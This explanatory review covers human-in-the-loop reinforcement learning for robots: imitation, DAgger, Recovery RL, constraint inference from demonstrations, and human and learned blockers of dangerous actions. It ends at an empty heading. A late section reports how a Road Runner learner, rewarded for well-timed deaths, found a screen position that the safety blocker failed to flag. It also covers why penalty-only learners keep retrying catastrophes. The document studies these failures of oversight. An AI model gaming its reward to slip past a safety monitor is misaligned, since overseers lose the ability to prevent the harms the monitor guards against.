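# Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning for robots: people as demonstrators, teachers and safety supervisors

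## How robots learn and where people enter the process

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts and receives a number, called the reward, that rates the result. An algorithm then adjusts the machine to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Much of the research developed using video games and simulators, where failed attempts have almost no consequences. On a real robot, they take time and sometimes break a motor, which is a large part of why people take part in the training. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2022) uses the name human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning for systems that receive demonstrations or evaluations from human teachers while they learn. In practice, people also block a robot's actions, take over its controls and tell it in words what to do.

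### One task and the terms for it

In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot arm to push an Ethernet plug into a recessed port. The plug usually catches on the housing if it arrives at a slight angle or the push is hesitant.

The *state* is the situation at a given moment. The robot can only infer it from sensor readings, here three camera images and the position of the gripper, but robotics papers often call those readings the "state" too. An *action* is one command to the motors, here a set of 14 numbers, and commands are sent fifty times a second. The *policy*, written π, is the learned function that turns a state into an action. The *reward* in this experiment came from a person, who marked each attempt as a success or a failure. It was 1 at the end of a successful attempt and 0 at every other moment, which researchers call a *sparse* reward.

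Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many attempts, because attempts vary. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an insertion that takes 66 steps earns a return of about 0.52, and one that takes 228 steps earns about 0.10. Discounting therefore favours faster insertions even when the reward only records success or failure.

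A *value function* estimates future return. $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in that state. The *advantage* of an action is $Q(s,a) - V(s)$. When the plug hovers a millimetre off-centre, pushing down has a negative advantage and shifting sideways has a positive one.

Many robot learners train two networks together, the policy (or *actor*) and a value function (the *critic*). The critic learns from records of single steps, each containing the state $s$, the action $a$, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. The algorithm moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the action that the current policy would take next. The actor shifts towards actions with high estimated values. At first only the final step of a successful attempt gains any value. Further updates spread that value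 back one step at a time, which is slow when an attempt lasts hundreds of steps. Xu and colleagues reduced the number of steps by having the policy output ten actions at a time; a version that chose one action at a time could not reliably match the policy they had started from.

### Why trial and error is hard on a real robot

A sparse reward is easy to check, and a beginner almost never earns it. Schoettler, Nair and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs*, had an arm plug in a USB connector, with a reward of 1 only when the plug made electrical contact. In 25 test attempts after training, two standard algorithms working alone succeeded 16% and 44% of the time. The better of the two, with a person's joystick demonstrations added, succeeded every time. (The paper's text describes all the methods as very successful with this reward,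 which its own results table contradicts.)

The demonstrations helped less than it appears from that 100% success rate. When the experimenters introduced an error of one millimetre into the socket's position, success fell to 32%. A simple hand-written controller also achieved 100% when the position was known exactly, so plugging in a connector at a known, fixed position is not much of a test of learning. With the error, the controller succeeded 60% of the time, and one of the combinations in which the algorithm learned adjustments on top of it succeeded 84% of the time.

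An engineer can make the reward less sparse by increasing it as the robot gets closer to the goal. Vecerik, Hester and colleagues (2017) tried this on insertion tasks in *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards*. Their learner settled with the plug against the outside of the socket, close to the goal in a straight line, and never explored around the opening. Schoettler and colleagues had a similar problem when they rewarded the robot for matching a picture of the finished task. The arm sometimes moved down in front of the socket or behind it.

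Exploration can also damage equipment. A robot has to try actions whose results nobody knows yet, often by adding random noise to its motor commands. Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a review built around their own experiments, warn that the resulting jerks can ruin gearboxes and actuators. In the walking experiments of *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020), random exploration meant that the researchers had to tighten screws and sometimes replace motors. Schoettler and colleagues had to keep replacing their USB plug because it wore smooth with use, which made insertion easier.

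Every attempt also takes time, and a person or a machine has to put the plug back afterwards. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), the company's own account of the Ethernet experiment, reports that 15 minutes of robot data took two hours to collect because of resets and other overhead. A bad policy can also end in a state from which the robot cannot recover, such as a broken glass in a cleaning task. *Leave no Trace* (2017) identifies the wait for a manual reset as the real bottleneck in many tasks, because data collection stops until the reset is done.

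Simulation avoids breakages and runs much faster than real time, but its physics and images never quite match reality. Ibarz and colleagues report that policies trained in simulation can fail badly on hardware. Connectors are difficult to insert even in simulation. In *WireCraft* (2026), a cable-handling benchmark, learners with access to the exact simulated state reliably inserted an Ethernet-style plug, but those using camera images often brought it near the socket and then failed to seat it.

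### Copying a person, and how the errors compound

A robot can skip most of this by imitating people. In *behaviour cloning*, a person performs the task many times, usually by *teleoperation* (steering the robot remotely through a joystick or a second pair of robot arms). The algorithm then trains a policy to output the person's action in each recorded state. This uses no reward and is the same kind of learning used to train programs to label photographs.

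Photographs, however, do not change according to the last label. A robot's next state depends on its last action. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out what follows. Suppose the cloned policy picks a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the states that the demonstrations cover. If errors had no consequences, a task of $T$ steps would bring about $T\epsilon$ of them. But one error can leave the plug at an angle that appears in no demonstration. The policy has nothing to copy there, and in the worst case every later step goes wrong as well. There are $T$ occasions for a first error, each with probability of about $\epsilon$, and each can spoil up to $T$ steps. Writing $C$ for the total cost of an attempt, at most 1 per step:

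$$C(\pi) \le C(\text{expert}) + T^{2}\epsilon$$

For an insertion of 250 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, $T\epsilon$ is 0.25 and $T^{2}\epsilon$ is 62.5.

Some problems do show this quadratic growth, so nobody can improve the bound in general. But it is a worst case, and the evidence from insertion tasks is mixed. Vecerik and colleagues found that pure imitation did poorly on all four of their simulated tasks. Nine years later, Xu and colleagues started from a large model trained on demonstrations, including one to ten hours collected for each task. It already inserted the Ethernet plug fairly reliably, but it was slow and would approach the port, back away a little, readjust and try again. On a harder task, driving a small screw, the model succeeded only 20% of the time before reinforcement learning and 65% after.

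### Labelling the learner's own mistakes: DAgger

More demonstrations of the same kind do not necessarily help, since a competent person rarely gets into the situations where the robot needs advice. The answer that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run that policy and record the states it gets into.
3. Have the expert label each of those states with the action the expert would have taken there.
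4. Add the new examples to the old ones, retrain on everything, and go back to step 2.

With DAgger, the error rate $\epsilon$ is measured on states that the learner itself visits, and the extra cost grows roughly as $uT\epsilon$ instead of $T^{2}\epsilon$. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. For a slightly crooked plug, $u$ is a few steps of realignment. If the robot has dropped the plug where the arm cannot reach it, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the improvement disappears.

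Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing video game, with a person supplying the correct steering for each image. Under the cloned policy, the kart kept falling off the track no matter how many demonstration laps the policy was trained on, because the laps were nearly all alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap per round, the kart stopped falling off.

The kart-racing game puts a fallen kart back on the track, but a robot in the same experiment would have hit something in the early rounds, while its policy was still bad. Labelling is also awkward for a person, who must name the right steering angle while the computer steers. Naming 14 motor commands at a time would be much harder. Robot researchers more often let the person take over and steer, then use those corrections as training data.

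Imitation limits how much a policy can improve. Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned their starting policy on the human interventions alone, as in DAgger. On the Ethernet task, the resulting policy succeeded about as often as the one trained with reinforcement learning, but it gained much less speed because it learned only from examples performed at human speed.

### Mixing human data with robot data

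To outperform the teacher while still using the teacher's data, the algorithm has to be *off-policy*, meaning it can learn from actions that another policy or a person chose. *On-policy* algorithms need fresh data from the current policy for each round of updates and then discard it.

The mixing works because of the critic's target, $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$. The reward $r$ and the next state $s'$ are the results of an action, whoever chose it, and only $a'$ comes from the current policy. A person's careful insertion and the robot's clumsy attempts can therefore be stored in the same *replay buffer*, and the algorithm can reuse each of them many times. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that this cuts the data needed by about a factor of ten compared with on-policy methods.

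Vecerik and colleagues put 100 human demonstrations per task into such a buffer, which took 10 to 15 minutes of robot time. On a real arm inserting a plastic clip, their learner improved faster with a sparse reward than a learner that had a carefully engineered reward but no demonstrations. In simulation, one demonstration was enough for the clip task, and the trained policies usually needed a quarter to half as many steps as the people.

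Putting demonstrations in a buffer is not enough. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a critic has to compare good actions with bad ones, and from a buffer full of expert behaviour it may learn which states are good without learning how to reach them. Their preferred remedy is to also reward the actor for staying close to the demonstrated actions, but mediocre demonstrations then limit how well the robot performs.

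Connector insertion is still a standard test of these mixtures. In *Generalists Act, Specialists Intervene* (2026), the buffer for a plug-and-latch task starts with human demonstrations and 50 of the robot's own insertion attempts. *Learning to Absorb Corrections* (2026) adds human corrections during training. It reports success rates of 68% on USB plugs and 78% on power plugs after 20,000 steps, higher than those of the other methods it tests at that point.

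### Starting from a model that already moves

Some recent robots start from a large pretrained model. A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) extends a VLM with a component that outputs robot movements. The VLA in the Ethernet experiment, π0.6, takes up to four camera images, a written instruction and the robot's joint readings, and outputs 50 actions that cover the next second of movement.

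Updating a vision-language-action (VLA) model after every attempt would be far too slow, so Xu and colleagues froze it and trained a small actor and critic on a compressed summary of its internal signals. The actor edits the movements that the VLA proposes and is penalized for straying far from them. Physical Intelligence reported that the median insertion then took 66 steps, compared with 228 for the VLA alone and 146 for skilled people steering the robot.

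### Who holds the controls

In that experiment, people steered the robot through the task beforehand, could take over during practice, decided when the small actor should replace the VLA, and judged every attempt. Waytowich, Goecks and Lawhern (2018), in *Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction*, sort such jobs by who is in control. The person has full control in demonstration, the person and the robot share control in intervention, and the robot has control in evaluation. Their scheme leaves out instruction. Najar and Chetouani (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, include it under advice, which they define as anything a teacher can communicate without performing the task. Advice covers both instructions about what to do next and judgements of what the robot has just done, and the robot stays in control for both.

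Intervention needs a further split, because stopping a robot and steering it give the learner different information.

| Role | Who moves the robot | What the learner gets | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The person | Actions for the whole task | Situations that only the robot's mistakes produce |
| Takeover | The robot, then the person for a while | Good actions from states the robot reached | Examples from moments when nobody stepped in |
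| Veto | The robot, until the person blocks an action | A sign that the action was unacceptable | A better action |
| Evaluation | The robot | A score, or a choice between two attempts from which it can learn a reward | The exact moment that earned the judgement |
| Instruction | The robot | What to do next | The movements themselves |

Evaluation requires the least skill from the person, who has to recognise a good insertion but need not be able to perform one. Waytowich and colleagues describe two difficulties. When a robot acts faster than a person can react, it is hard to tell which action a "bad" refers to. People also raise their standards as the robot improves, so an attempt that earned praise early in training may earn none later. Supervising by intervention is limited by the need for somebody to keep watching, since some tasks take millions of steps. Celemin and colleagues note that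 teachers in every role are inconsistent and make mistakes.

### Safe while learning, or safe afterwards

*Safety during training* concerns the harm a robot does while it still acts badly, and *safety of the finished policy* concerns how it behaves later, possibly with nobody watching. For both, researchers count *constraint violations*, which are events the robot must avoid, separately from task failures. For example, if a robot arm is inserting a plug, missing the port is a task failure, but pushing the plug into the housing until the housing cracks is a constraint violation.

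A policy's final performance reveals little about how often it failed during training. When Xu and colleagues withheld the VLA's proposed movements from the actor, the Ethernet policy eventually performed just as well, but failed many more times during training. Those failures were missed insertions, but on a more fragile task the additional failures could break parts.

Some safeguards during training work without a human supervisor. Ibarz and colleagues programmed their grasping robots to reject any command that would move the arm outside the space above the bin, and they recommend a force sensor that stops the arm on impact. Such rules cover only the hazards an engineer has thought to model, so a person still needs to watch for many others.

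Ibarz and colleagues warn that even after safe training, a policy can act unexpectedly and dangerously in situations that training never included. They add disturbances during training to expose the policy to more situations, and they keep automatic shut-offs on the finished robot. A human supervisor can make this problem worse. If someone stops the arm before every collision, the data may contain no collisions, and unless the algorithm learns from the stops themselves, nothing in training teaches the policy to avoid collisions when the supervisor is absent.

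## Showing a robot what is dangerous: Recovery RL

A robot learning by ordinary trial and error cannot avoid a destructive action until it has tried that action or a similar one, as Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*. People can instead cause accidents on purpose before training, under controlled conditions, and record them. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, designed an algorithm around such recordings. The recordings need not show the task, only ways of breaking the rules.

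### Training a critic on accidents

Each recorded step contains the state, the action, the next state and a label $c$, which is 1 if the state violates a constraint and 0 if it does not. From these steps the algorithm trains a *risk critic*, a value function that estimates future violations instead of future reward:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = c + (1-c)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\right]$$

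If the state is already a violation, the risk is 1 and the attempt ends. Otherwise the risk is the next step's risk multiplied by a risk discount $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ between 0 and 1. Training spreads risk backwards from each recorded collision, as an ordinary critic spreads value backwards from each success.

Suppose the risk discount is 0.65 and the robot must change course whenever the risk exceeds 0.3. A violation that is certain to happen in two steps has a risk of 0.65², or about 0.42, so the robot changes course. If the violation is three steps away, the risk is about 0.27 and the robot continues. The estimate depends on both how far away a violation is and how likely it is, so a violation two steps away with an even chance of happening has a risk of about 0.21, which is also too low to make the robot change course.

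Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned the discount and the threshold for each task. On their real robot they used a discount of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.05, so a violation that is certain to happen in five steps just exceeds the threshold (0.55⁵ is 0.0503). A higher discount gives earlier warning, but in the navigation tasks too high a discount spread the risk over so much of the map that the critic could hardly separate safe positions from unsafe ones.

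### Why there are two policies

Recovery RL trains a *task policy*, which pursues only the task reward, and a *recovery policy*, which looks for the action with the lowest estimated risk. The recovery policy and the risk critic begin their training on the recorded accidents. Practice then runs as follows:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The risk critic estimates the risk of that action.
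3. If the risk is within the threshold, the robot performs the action. If not, the recovery policy chooses another one.
4. The algorithm stores the result and updates both policies and the critic.

If the recovery policy has taken over, the algorithm in step 4 stores the action the task policy proposed, together with what actually happened, as training data for the task policy. A push towards the wall then appears in the data as an action that ends with the arm moving away from the wall. Without this relabelling, the data would contain no trace of the push, and the task policy could keep proposing it. In a test without relabelling, the robot rarely completed its task. The critic and the recovery policy learn instead from the action the robot performed.

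Most earlier methods train a single policy on the reward minus a weighted penalty for risk. If the weight is too low, the policy pursues the task even when that causes crashes, and if it is too high, the policy may hardly move. Recovery RL uses separate policies for the task and for safety, so no one has to find the right weight. In a block-pulling task, the results of the single-policy methods depended heavily on the weight, whereas Recovery RL kept violations fairly low over a range of thresholds.

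A drawback of separating the task and recovery policies is that the robot must keep running the recovery policy and the critic after training. During training, the recovery policy overrode most of the task policy's most dangerous actions, so there is no reason to expect the task policy to be safe by itself.

### Seven tasks and their accidents

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the algorithm on six simulated tasks and one task on a physical robot, the da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a surgical robot with delicate, cable-driven arms. The robot had to bring the tip of its instrument to within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles, using only images from an overhead camera.

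| Task | What counts as a violation | Recorded steps | Steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open navigation 1 | Hitting an obstacle or the boundary | 8,000 | 455 |
| Open navigation 2 | Hitting an obstacle or the boundary | 8,000 | 778 |
| Maze | Hitting a wall | 10,000 | 1,163 |
| Maze, from images | Hitting a wall | 20,000 | 3,466 |
| Pulling out a block | Tilting any block by 15° or more | 20,000 | 363 |
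| Pulling out a block past a moving arm | Tilting a block or touching the arm | 20,000 | 896 |
| Surgical robot | Touching an obstacle | 6,000 | 649 |

The researchers wrote simple controllers to cause these accidents, rather than having a person steer the robot. Some controllers started the robot at random places and drove it at the nearest obstacle. Others moved the gripper towards the blocks and added random noise once it was close. The researchers therefore had to know what an accident looks like and write a script that produces one. The method could also use accidents caused by a person at the controls, but the experiments do not show how good those would be.

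The main measure was the number of successes divided by the number of violations during training, with 1 added to each count. By this measure, Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times better than the next best method in simulation, over ten runs per task. On the surgical robot it did about three times better, over three runs, but the researchers compared it with only two alternatives there, a learner that ignored constraints and a single policy with a risk penalty. The learner that ignored constraints never made progress from the harder of the two starting positions.

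The ratio makes the method look slightly better than it is because it excludes the accidents recorded before training. On the surgical robot, those recordings include 649 steps with a violation. The accidents were controlled, and the single policy with a risk penalty had the same recordings, but a real arm still touched real obstacles. The researchers also chose the risk discount and threshold to suit Recovery RL and reused them for the other methods, although they tuned the penalty weights separately. In the task with the moving arm, Recovery RL completed fewer attempts than the most successful alternative.

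On the block-pulling task, performance dropped sharply when the researchers left out the training on recorded accidents. It dropped much less when they kept that training but stopped updating the critic and recovery policy during practice. Training on a sample of 1,000 of the 20,000 recorded steps also worked well. If that sample had the same proportion of violations as the full set, it contained only about 18.

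The remaining violations had different causes in different tasks. In the block-pulling task, more than 95% happened after the critic had detected the danger and while the recovery policy was in control, but the robot could not get out of it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that in such cases the critic could be used to call a person for help. That would not have worked on the surgical robot, where none of the violations happened under the recovery policy, because the critic had underestimated the risk each time and would not have triggered a call.

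### Safe demonstrations as a boundary for exploration

Deliberate accidents are acceptable when the obstacle is a piece of printed plastic, but if it is a person's hand, the only real-world data available will come from safe behavior. Several of the same researchers had already worked with such data in an earlier algorithm, SAVED, described in *Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2019).

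SAVED starts from demonstrations that complete the task safely but clumsily. It learns a model of how the robot moves and uses it to plan several steps ahead. It accepts a plan only if the plan ends close to a state from which the robot has completed the task before, and if the share of repeated simulations that break a constraint stays below a set limit. The robot can therefore pass through unfamiliar states as long as the plan ends near a familiar one, and each new success adds to the set of familiar states.

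The researchers tried this on surgical knot-tying, with a learned policy for one arm and a hand-written one for the other. They engineered 100 demonstrations and required the learning arm to stay within a centimetre of them. Over 50 training attempts, which took about an hour, SAVED tied the knot more than 75% of the time, while the two other learning methods succeeded less than 5% of the time. After training, SAVED succeeded in all 20 trials and took about 22 time steps, compared with 34 in the demonstrations. One of the unsuccessful methods also rarely broke the constraint, so a low violation count means little unless the robot also makes progress on the task.

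SAVED learned from demonstrations where the task could be finished, but a user had to write the constraint as a test that a program can apply to any state. Such a test is easy to write for a one-centimetre tube but hard to write for most household accidents. Recovery RL needs only labelled examples, though somebody still has to arrange the labels. On the surgical robot, a neural network trained to recognise collisions supplied the labels. Thananjeyan and colleagues did not compare the two algorithms directly.

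### Inferring a constraint from the shortcuts nobody took

A third possibility is to infer the constraint from the safe demonstrations. If people in a hurry keep walking around one patch of floor, there is probably something wrong with it. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) turned this reasoning into an algorithm in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*. They assume they know how the robot moves and what cost, such as path length, the demonstrator is trying to minimise. The algorithm generates lower-cost routes to the same goal. Each must break an unknown constraint somewhere, or the demonstrator would have taken it.

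The algorithm divides the space into cells and looks for a labelling $O(z)$, 1 for forbidden and 0 for allowed, that satisfies two conditions for every demonstration and every shortcut:

$$\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{demonstration}} O(z) = 0 \qquad\qquad \sum_{z\,\in\,\text{shortcut}} O(z) \ge 1$$

A 5 × 5 grid has 2²⁵ possible forbidden regions, about 34 million. Chou and colleagues provided four demonstrations around a U-shaped obstacle. Using only the fact that the demonstrated cells were safe reduced the possibilities to 256, and adding the shortcuts reduced them to three. No further demonstration could distinguish among those three, because no shortcut passes through just one of the two cells in doubt.

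So the inference rules out only places where demonstrators had a reason to go and did not. A straight path to the goal shows only that the path itself is safe, because there was no shortcut to avoid. Chou and colleagues also proved that the method can establish with certainty at most an outer shell of the forbidden region, as thick as the longest single step. Any route into the interior also crosses the shell, so the shell alone can explain why nobody took it. A complete shell would still keep a moving robot out of the interior, which makes this limit less serious.

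### Too many constraints fit the same demonstrations

The obvious objection is that careful demonstrators leave no data about danger, and a great many different constraints fit what they do leave. A probabilistic version of the method makes the difficulty easy to see. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the constraints that make the demonstrations most probable, and tested the approach on recordings of people walking around an obstacle. In the simplest case, where actions have predictable results, the probability of a route $\tau$ with total reward $R(\tau)$ under a set of constraints $C$ is

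$$p(\tau \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{Z_C}$$

where $Z_C$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all the routes that $C$ allows. Banning any route that no demonstrator took makes $Z_C$ smaller and every demonstration more probable. If nothing else restrains the search, the best-scoring constraint forbids everything except the demonstrations.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) report in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* that earlier methods often learned constraints of this kind, and they reproduced the failure in a simulated maze. From demonstrations of a single task, their network learned walls that did not exist and would have blocked more than half of the other tasks.

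One remedy is to prefer fewer constraints. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes Scobee and Sastry's search, which starts with no constraints and repeatedly adds the one that most raises the probability of the demonstrations. According to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), methods of this type generally aim for the smallest set of constraints that best explains the data. This prevents the robot from learning constraints that don't exist, but it also leaves the robot free to approach any hazard that no demonstrator had a reason to go near.

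*Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) takes a more cautious approach. It classifies a state as safe or unsafe only if that classification holds under every constraint consistent with the demonstrations. All other states remain unknown, and the robot can avoid them where possible.

Kim and colleagues addressed this problem by using more varied demonstrations. A rule such as "do not break the plates" holds whether the robot is making toast or washing up, and in each task the demonstrator avoids different shortcuts that would break the rule. From demonstrations of ten tasks in the same maze, their method approximately recovered the walls without the learner ever entering the real maze. They had to fit a single constraint to all ten tasks together, because averaging ten constraints learned separately did not work. The demonstrators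 were trained policies, not people. Kim and colleagues also calculated that identifying a constraint exactly could take as many different expert policies as there are combinations of state and action. They argue that this precision is unnecessary, because the constraint only needs to be right in places where some reward might lead the robot.

If the variety of demonstrations matters most, it makes sense to choose them deliberately. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025), the algorithm uses what it has learned so far to select start and goal positions, then requests a demonstration between them. In simulation and on a real seven-joint arm, this method recovered the constraint more accurately than using demonstrations between random points.

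None of this helps if the demonstrator's aims differ from the assumed ones. A driver who takes a longer route for the view would appear to be avoiding a hazard. Chou and colleagues allowed for imperfect people in a driving simulator by treating a route as certainly unsafe only if it cost less than 90% as much as the person's route, and as possibly unsafe if it cost between 90% and 100% as much. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) estimates the cost function and the constraint together, although the researchers still have to specify the general form of each.

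### Imagined accidents and videos of people

The newest methods still learn from shortcuts the demonstrator declined, but they need less prior knowledge. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025) simulates random robot inputs, keeps those that would have scored better than the demonstration, and fits constraints that rule them out. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) does this without being given the physics. It trains a model of the robot's movement on the safe demonstrations, adds noise to the demonstrated actions, and uses the model to predict the results. If the predicted reward, including estimated later reward, is higher than the demonstrator's, the altered sequence becomes an example of a violation. Because these violations are only simulated, the method doesn't need the staged accidents that Recovery RL requires.

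In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the learned and true forbidden areas (shared area divided by combined area) averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for the main rival method, ICSDICE, even though ICSDICE also had data that might include violations. On five simulated walking and running robots, the new method reduced violations by 35% to 97% compared with ICSDICE. A four-legged robot with a blocked area still spent about 15 of every 1,000 time steps inside it, compared with 82 under ICSDICE. Recovery RL requires labelled violations, and those in ICSDICE's data were unlabelled, so this comparison does not show that safe data is better than recorded accidents. Zhang and colleagues also assume a known reward, and their model is least reliable away from the demonstrations, which is where the imagined accidents happen.

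Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to real robots in *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* by restricting the types of constraint their system considers. The system tracks a few points on each object in a video with depth information. It mainly considers limits on distance and tilt, such as keeping a cup away from an obstacle and within 30 degrees of upright. It assumes that the demonstrator wants to move things as little as possible. Inference takes seconds because there are so few candidate constraints.

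In 1,000 simulated trials of a robot arm carrying a cup, all of the new system's plans avoided the obstacle, compared with 97.7% for a method that used a vision-language model to propose the constraints. The gap was larger for a simulated car, at 100% against 60.8%. The new system's rate fell to 92% when two arms had to move a rope past an obstacle.

Qiu and colleagues used videos of a person doing two further tasks by hand, pouring from a cup and placing a hammer on a shelf. A real robot arm then attempted each task five times from varied starting positions, and all ten attempts reached the goal and respected the learned constraints. Ten attempts are few, however, and a robot that respects an inaccurate constraint may still be unsafe. Across the experiments on real robots, the learned safety distances were off by between 0.4 and 4.5 cm. The robots were also following computed plans, so these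 trials do not show how many accidents a robot would have while practising by trial and error under a constraint learned from video.

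## Blocking dangerous actions: the Trial without Error experiment

Recorded accidents and safe demonstrations teach a robot about danger before it starts practising. A person can also watch the practice and block each dangerous action just before it happens. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this on three Atari video games, without robots, and its "catastrophes" were game events that the researchers had declared unacceptable. The experiment is still useful for understanding robots because it tests blocking on its own. The supervisors never played the game for the learner, whereas a safety driver who takes over a car also shows it a better action.

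### From a human veto to a learned one

The procedure has three phases:

1. A new learner starts to play, with the game slowed down. At every step, a person sees the situation and the action the learner proposes. If the action would cause a catastrophe, the person replaces it with a safe one, and the learner gets a penalty instead of its reward.
2. The researchers pause the game and train a classifier, the *blocker*, to predict from the situation and the proposed action whether the person would block it.
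3. The blocker takes over from the person, and the learner practises at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

The blocker scores each action and blocks those above a threshold. Because a missed catastrophe is worse than a needless block, the threshold can start very low, then rise until the learner can make progress.

Two of the researchers watched the agents play. They did not need to be skilled at the games, because they had chosen catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong would not have qualified, since the decisive mistake often comes hundreds of frames earlier.

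| Game | Catastrophe | Substitute action | Human oversight | Without oversight | With oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | Always "up" | About 4 hours | Over 10,000 catastrophes | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | The same move without firing | About 4 hours | Over 10,000 catastrophes | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on level 1 | The learner chooses again | About 4.5 hours | Over 10,000 catastrophes; 0.005 deaths per frame | 0.0001 deaths per frame |

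Blocking dangerous actions did not seem to lower the learner's score. The learner mastered Pong and played Space Invaders well. Across the games, its reward rose faster and ended higher than that of a comparison learner that received the penalties but could carry out every action. At least in Road Runner, part of that gap came from the penalties included in the comparison learner's reward rather than from a difference in skill.

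### Why a penalty alone did not work

The comparison learner came to avoid most catastrophes, but never stopped causing them. In Pong the penalty was larger than anything it could win in a game, so a weak incentive cannot be the reason. (It may be part of the reason in Space Invaders, where the algorithm capped all rewards and penalties at the same size.)

Saunders and colleagues attribute these repeated attempts to forgetting. A neural network keeps adjusting to its recent experience, and once the learner avoids the forbidden zone, that experience no longer contains examples of it. Eventually the network forgets to avoid the zone, and the learner tries to enter it again. To check this, the researchers counted how often a trained Pong learner attempted a catastrophe that the blocker then stopped, and found that it happened about once in 80 games. The rate fell to about once in 330 games when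 they switched off further learning, and to zero when they also made the learner always pick its top-rated action. Making it always pick that action while learning continued did not help.

The blocker therefore has to stay in place as long as the agent keeps learning, much as Recovery RL has to keep its risk critic running.

### How the Road Runner learner got past the blocker

In Road Runner, the player runs from a coyote. Dying at the right moment on level 1 lets the player repeat part of the level, which earns more points than struggling through level 2. The reward therefore encouraged the deaths that the blocker had to prevent.

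The first blocker learned from 20,000 labelled frames of early play and kept deaths rare for most of the first 16 million frames of training. Then the learner learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The blocker didn't stop this, presumably because the position looked unlike its training examples, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. This is a case of *distribution shift*, since the blocker had learned from a beginner's behaviour and then had to judge a much more experienced player. Random exploration makes the problem worse, because the learner may eventually find and repeat any rewarding way to die that the blocker misses.

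The reward does not fully explain the difference between the games. Saunders and colleagues also tested the Pong blocker on a learner that they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone, and the blocker still stopped every attempt. The simplicity of the rule probably mattered more. Whether a Pong paddle is too low depends on little more than its height, but in Road Runner the player can run into the coyote in many different ways.

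Labelling errors mattered too. After the failure, the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labels, without adding new situations, and retrained the blocker. Deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, which is still about one death every 10,000 frames.

### What the oversight costs

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time $C$ needed to train a blocker as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

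where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person takes to judge one action, $\rho$ is the number of actions the person has to watch for each catastrophic one, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the blocker needs. For Pong, that was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours.

Suppose a harder task takes one second per action, one action in 10,000 is catastrophic, and the blocker needs 1,000 examples of catastrophic actions. A person would then have to supervise for 1 × 10,000 × 1,000 seconds, allowing 9,999 of every 10,000 actions. Those ten million seconds are about 2,800 hours, or 70 working weeks of 40 hours.

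By this formula, a safer learner takes more human time to supervise. Once the Pong learner had mostly stopped attempting catastrophes, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Labelling would have taken 110 days if the experiment had started with such a learner. A robot that starts from a competent pretrained policy would have the same problem.

The penalties can also slow down data collection. In Space Invaders, the learner starts on the left. After the person had blocked it from shooting the left-hand barrier, it stayed away from all three barriers. Saunders and colleagues estimated that collecting examples for the other two barriers would take 70 hours. They avoided this delay by starting some games in the centre or on the right.

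Even so, the blocker saved a lot of labour. The conference version, *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2018), estimates that a person would have needed 125 hours to supervise all of the Space Invaders training.

### Ways to reduce the cost

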